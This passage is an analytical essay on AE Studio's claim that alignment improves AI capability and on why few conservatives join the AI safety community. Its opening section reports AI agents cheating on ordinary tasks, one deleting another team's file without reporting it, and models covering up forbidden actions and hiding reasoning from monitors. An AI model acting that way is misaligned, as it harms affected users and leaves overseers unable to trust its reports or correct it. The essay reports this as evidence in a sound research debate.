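Tests from 2026 are relevant to the critic's distinction between ability and tendency. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in the same month, but Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gave a figure of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also described an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it, although it could have left the file alone.

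These rates don't completely separate tendency from ability, since a weaker model may cheat because it can't do the task honestly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the causes more directly and concluded, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on its capability. That supports the critic. But when AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models called the attempts wrong less than half the time. They often described the actions as allowed, and the institute thought genuine misunderstanding might be one reason. Better understanding might still fix part of the problem.

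The low scores give AE Studio's pitch some support. Companies sell these agents to customers who don't want them to cheat, and two of the companies with the most capable models have made cheating rare. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) adds further support. Anthropic had its model Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and privacy violations, and Claude found fixes for all ten without degrading the trained models' capabilities. For failures that researchers can already measure, the alignment tax may be close to zero.

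The evidence is more worrying for the failures that can't be measured, which were the critic's concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, explained that the team increasingly needs to look inside models to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens and to anticipate how training will affect alignment. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The newest models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading that reasoning. The critic's description of the weaker kind of alignment included the qualifier "as far as we can see", and researchers may soon be able to detect less than they can now.

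### AE Studio's pitch after 2024

AE Studio first made its claim stronger. In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (February 2025), Rosenblatt told policymakers that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". He compared it to the F-16, a light fighter that military leaders at first dismissed as naive but air forces around the world later bought because it won fights. Three days earlier, a LessWrong post listed under Rosenblatt's name had compared alignment to clean energy. He repeated the line about alignment as "just another capability" that the critic had attacked three months before, but conceded that not every technique would have a negative tax.

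Rosenblatt listed ten recent papers as evidence. Several describe ways to make language models better at mathematics or planning by having them check or revise their own work. This makes the models more accurate but is little evidence of what they would do with more power. Another paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that averaging a model's internal settings from before and after safety training gave the best balance between alignment and the abilities that the training had damaged. This is a useful way to reduce a positive tax from RLHF, but AE Studio had used RLHF as its main example of a technique with a negative tax.

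He suggested grants, computing credits and preference in government contracts for firms that adopted the best alignment methods, but no penalties for those that ignored alignment. He also suggested automated AI researchers to speed up the work, and wanted computing centres on federal land to reserve some capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. Again, he did not say who would check that it was alignment research. Near the end he asked others in the field to treat "us conservatives" as equal partners and not to avoid hard truths, which is close to what the critic had asked of AE Studio.

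By November 2026 the company had moved closer to the critic's view on the technical question. AE Studio wrote on its website that RLHF and similar methods shape how a model behaves but "don't align the model underneath", and that their failures get worse as systems get smarter. It still wanted alignment that improves capability, but now because it expected future models to keep changing after release, in a process that would remove any safety feature that makes a model less capable and keep one that makes it more capable. This is a better argument than the one about RLHF, because it explains why a negative tax would matter even to someone who doesn't care about profits. It also makes the missing discovery more important, since it implies that ordinary safety training won't last. The company now had a simpler message for government, that alignment makes AI reliable under pressure and the nation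 that has it can trust AI "with the mission".

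## Whether alignment and its community already leaned left

Many participants assumed that AI safety already leaned left, but they meant different things by it. AE Studio mostly meant how officials talked about AI risk and how Republicans heard them. The self-described centrist was worried about the technical aim, and suspected that an "aligned" AI would be one that shared its maker's left-wing views. The longest exchanges were about the community, whose members are mostly progressive. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, progressive researchers could develop a politically neutral technique, and a politician could still describe it in a way that offends one party's voters.

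### The message

*Making a conservative case for alignment* criticized "Everything-Bagel" politics, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein's phrase for loading every government project with all of a party's other goals. AE Studio took the point from Dean Ball, who had made it just after the election in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. Ball's first example was the effort to build semiconductor factories in America, which he thought the Biden administration had burdened with goals on climate, race and unions.

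Ball's example from AI was the Risk Management Framework, in which the federal standards agency NIST advises AI developers to consult environmental groups and affected communities, among others, about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. Ball accepted this as voluntary guidance but objected that state lawmakers had begun citing the framework in AI bills, sometimes as a minimum standard that companies must meet.

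Ball wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cultural cause, and that they were "not wholly wrong". Some already wanted to disband the US AI Safety Institute. He quoted what the administration had written, but cited no poll or vote to show how Republicans had reacted. His list of states with proposed or enacted AI bias laws also includes Texas, where Republicans control the legislature.

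AE Studio's most specific evidence was a letter to OpenAI signed by five Democrats and no Republicans. This appears to be the letter that five U.S. senators sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2024. "Five Democrats" is slightly wrong, because NM Political Report's *Lujan others request info on OpenAI allegations* lists four Democrats and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with them.

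The senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, and whether it would let government agencies test its next model before release. They also asked about foreign theft of its models and about contracts that punished former employees for criticising the company. They justified their questions by citing national security and economic competitiveness. No Republicans signed the letter, but unrelated progressive demands weren't the reason, since none of its twelve questions was about discrimination or the environment. The only obviously partisan touch was a request for documents on OpenAI's commitments to the "Biden-Harris administration".

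At least one Republican had similar worries. Ten days later, Grassley (2024), a senator from Iowa, also sent OpenAI a letter. He cited a newspaper report that the company had rushed tests meant to prevent catastrophic harm, but he mainly asked whether its contracts stopped employees from talking to regulators. A week after that, two more Democrats asked about safety reviews and whistleblowers, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). Members of both parties were concerned that summer, but they wrote separately.

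AE Studio suspected that both parties would have signed such a letter earlier in the year, and there is some evidence for this. In April 2024, King joined two Republicans and a Democrat in proposing federal oversight of the most extreme AI risks. But the parties were still working together after the post appeared. A month later, in December, the same four senators and another Democrat introduced a bill on the subject.

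The partisan divide was less clear a year later. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that local candidates from both parties had won votes by campaigning for limits on AI. Some of Trump's prominent allies disagreed with his effort to stop state regulation. By then a politician could oppose the AI industry without sounding left-wing, though voters who disliked the industry weren't necessarily worried about extinction.

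### Aligned with whom

The centrist thought that alignment advocates faced two obstacles with conservatives. One was the claimed level of danger, which the centrist also doubted. The other was that people talked about alignment as if it meant aligning AI with the "obviously very leftist companies" that make it, rather than with its user, as the centrist thought it should. The centrist asked why a conservative should favour "aligning it against them", and guessed that advocates talked this way to win over the left. The centrist added that the officials AE Studio was meeting would want AI aligned with the government.

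The centrist would never bother to ask an AI many things, expecting leftist rhetoric or an answer to a different question. The centrist considered this a plain alignment failure that nobody in the field seemed to care about. In its reply, AE Studio praised "a good distillation of the key bottlenecks" that anyone talking to lawmakers should keep in mind, but didn't say what developers should do about left-leaning models.

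The centrist admitted to assuming the lean, "fairly or not", but there is evidence for it. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* that recent studies had found a consistent liberal orientation in the ethical and political answers of most commercial language models. They treated its causes as unsettled. The lean could come, for example, from the text models learn from or the people who rate their answers.

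A company with conservative owners could use the same training to produce a conservative model, so the technique itself isn't left-wing. Aligning AI with the user would still involve political choices, because somebody has to decide when a model should refuse. Most conservatives would want it to refuse to help a user make nerve gas.

Agreeing was also awkward for AE Studio, because its post had criticised the left for confusing existential risk with bias in AI systems, and a political slant is a kind of bias. A conservative who supports alignment because chatbots sound too progressive is confusing the same two things. Pointing to the chatbots' slant may still be a useful way to get a conservative's attention, but it gives them no reason to worry about an AI that escapes human control.

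The reader who doubted that one group's values make an easier target for alignment also thought companies' current training methods were much more pluralistic than "alignment to one group" suggests, because large numbers of people with different opinions keep correcting a model until it generally behaves. The reader admitted that the people who build and test these systems have very unusual attitudes, but thought companies could fix this by recruiting more widely.

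The post's warmest supporter accepted all of this but still worried that an AGI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might follow those values to conclusions that people hate, with nobody able to stop it. The supporter preferred an AGI that takes instructions from about five people. The worry is a reasonable safety argument for obedience, but obedience makes the choice of those five people extremely important. A conservative who distrusts technology companies would gain little from a perfectly obedient AI if the people instructing it all worked at one of those companies.

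In 2025, two alignment researchers with conservative views made a more philosophical case on LessWrong. They argued that mainstream alignment theory is liberal because it treats disagreement as a problem to dissolve, when conflict between values helps to give life meaning. Among other ideas, they criticized coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. A self-described liberal replied that the proposal predicts more agreement but doesn't depend on it, since the AI would act only where people's wishes are compatible. It would be anti-conservative only if further thought made people less conservative. Another critic argued that people tolerate each other's values today because they need each other, and that a powerful AI would not need anyone. This seems to give safety researchers of any political view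 a practical reason to want close agreement between AI and humans. The conservative researchers had a stronger point when they said that many people in the field expect human values to converge.

### Why so few conservatives joined

The survey result surprised one reader, who "did not know things were this bad" and blamed the community's expectation that members use people's preferred pronouns. The reader wrote that any community may set its own standards, but one that requires politically coded speech shouldn't be shocked if 70% of its members are on one side and under 2% on the other. The reader also complained that someone had openly described the lack of right-wingers as "keeping rat spaces clean" ("rat" is short for rationalist) and that nobody had objected.

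Another commenter, who had read the discussion on X behind this argument, understood it to mean instead that some people on the right stay away because the community has many transgender members, regardless of what it requires anyone to say. The commenter found this plausible, since Americans tend to choose to live near people who share their politics. The difference matters for anyone who wants to attract more conservatives, because a group can change a rule about speech but can't make its transgender members less visible without treating them badly.

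Others traced the cause further back, to LessWrong's early writing, much of which was militantly atheist and used religion as its main example of irrationality. One commenter argued that nobody had ever really disowned this. A second approved of the atheism, because the site would otherwise fill up with newcomers asking whether an AI can have a soul, and accepted that it would drive some conservatives away. This commenter also thought LessWrong should show its independence by pushing back against foolish ideas on the left.

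The commenter who had defended the pronoun explanation replied that atheism was probably the smaller filter, especially for intelligent conservatives who care about the truth. This commenter wrote that Ben Shapiro and Jordan Peterson had both called the intellectual case for atheism strong and were still very popular on the right. Someone answered that a conservative who admits the case is strong is hardly typical, and that atheism had set a baseline from which later norms grew. A third participant remembered the early site as blunt about beliefs but perfectly civil to religious members. A religious reader could have experienced both, and civility may not help much if the founding essays treat that reader's faith as the standard example of an error.

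The first reader granted that a movement centred in California would have more progressives anyway, but this explains only a little of the imbalance. In 2024, registered Democrats outnumbered registered Republicans in California by somewhat less than two to one, while the reader put the community's ratio of progressives to conservatives at 35 to one. The San Francisco Bay Area is more Democratic than the state as a whole, which explains some of the difference, but many people who read LessWrong or work on alignment live elsewhere.

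Another explanation, from a commenter, was that the in-person community in Berkeley had absorbed its neighbours' politics, while the website still tolerated dissent. If most alignment researchers come through Berkeley, or spend a lot of time with people who do, the city's social scene could affect their politics more than the forum does. The commenter relied on the writers Sarah Constantin and Zvi Mowshowitz. In 2017 Constantin had described the Berkeley community as a haven for outcasts whose core value was tolerating eccentric people unconditionally, and Mowshowitz thought it had lost its standards and its mission. Both were complaining about a loss of purpose. A group that tolerant should also accept conservatives, so their account doesn't fully explain why conservatives stayed away.

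A member of the Lightcone team, which runs LessWrong, gave a more recent account. They said the Berkeley scene used to have almost no boundaries beyond who got invited to parties, and its one community space was open to nearly anyone. Lightcone had since hosted its own spaces and events, asked for references and looked into suspicions of bad behaviour. The team member said this had made it much easier for rationalists to have a culture distinct from Berkeley's. This account addresses the complaint about standards more than the question of politics, since the team member didn't claim that more conservatives had come.

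### Rules and customs

One sceptic of the pronoun explanation looked for an official pronoun policy at LessWrong, the LessOnline gathering and EA Global, effective altruism's conference series, and found none. The commenter jefftk then pointed out that the EA Forum does require people to use others' preferred pronouns. EA Global's code of conduct doesn't mention pronouns, but jefftk expected organisers to treat deliberate misgendering as offensive or discriminatory behaviour. Someone who would have handled a pronoun dispute on LessWrong didn't remember ever ruling on one and could imagine deciding either way.

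The sceptic considered it misleading to tell newcomers that they must say certain things or face exclusion, since nobody has to post on the EA Forum to be a rationalist. A moderator can rewrite a forum's rules in an afternoon, but a custom changes only as many people start to behave differently. A conservative who wrongly believes that a rule exists may also stay away unnecessarily.

The other side said that custom has much the same effect. A regular at several rationalist gatherings expected that many of them would exclude anyone who insisted on pronouns based on sex. The defender of the pronoun explanation noted that Yudkowsky, the closest the community has to a leader, had made politely accepting pronoun requests a condition of welcome. But the regular usually used "they" for visibly transgender people, and nobody had objected. The custom was therefore looser in practice than "compelled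 speech" suggests, though still strict enough to put off someone who rejects it on principle.

The two people who argued longest about gender were fairly close on manners. Both generally used the pronouns people asked for, and neither wanted a crowd to punish an honest mistake. One stressed that refusing people this respect makes them suffer, and gave the example of an employer responsible for the well-being of transgender staff. The other resented pressure to accept a particular theory of gender and didn't want to be in a community where people had to watch what they said. Organisers can't stay neutral, because a firm rule and the lack of one each reassure some people and put off others.

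### What could separate the explanations

In a 2012 survey of nearly 1,200 LessWrong readers, before pronouns became a major subject in American politics, 3% called themselves conservatives and 83% were atheists. About a decade later, 2% of the readers who answered a similar question chose "conservative". Most of the shortage of conservatives therefore came before the argument about pronouns, which makes atheism or some other early cause a more likely explanation. The pronoun norm could still have contributed, because people who later left over it may have been among the roughly 30% of readers who chose "libertarian" in 2012.

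The other explanations make predictions too. If atheism is the main reason the community has few conservatives, secular conservatives should be about as common there as among other young programmers. If Berkeley is the main reason, conservatives should make up a larger share of the people who take part only online and from far away than of those who go to parties there. AE Studio published its anonymised survey data, but the whole sample includes only six conservatives, too few to learn much by dividing them into groups.

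The same survey also suggests an explanation that commenters overlooked. Both alignment researchers and effective altruists placed little value on tradition and scored well above the general population on openness, a personality trait that psychologists associate with liberal views. They also scored high on conscientiousness, which is more weakly linked to conservatism. Perhaps the idea that machines may soon outthink humanity attracts people who like strange new ideas, few of whom are conservative. If so, being friendlier to conservatives would only modestly increase their number. However, about nine in ten of the alignment researchers were men, and men are on average somewhat more conservative than women, so the shortage of conservatives is larger than it first looks.

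The best people to ask would be conservatives who left the community or considered joining and decided against it, but AE Studio's survey would have missed most of them. Commenters relied mainly on personal experience and things they had read. The defender of the pronoun explanation admitted they had no inside knowledge, and the commenter who blamed Berkeley was openly speculating. Another believed that today's standards would have got a well-known member banned in 2012, looked for the evidence, and then decided not to publish it.

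The commenter who wanted more resistance to left-wing ideas proposed a quick test: name three "wrong and stupid" things the average Democrat believes, and imagine how LessWrong would react to a post listing them. Nobody in the thread posted such a list.
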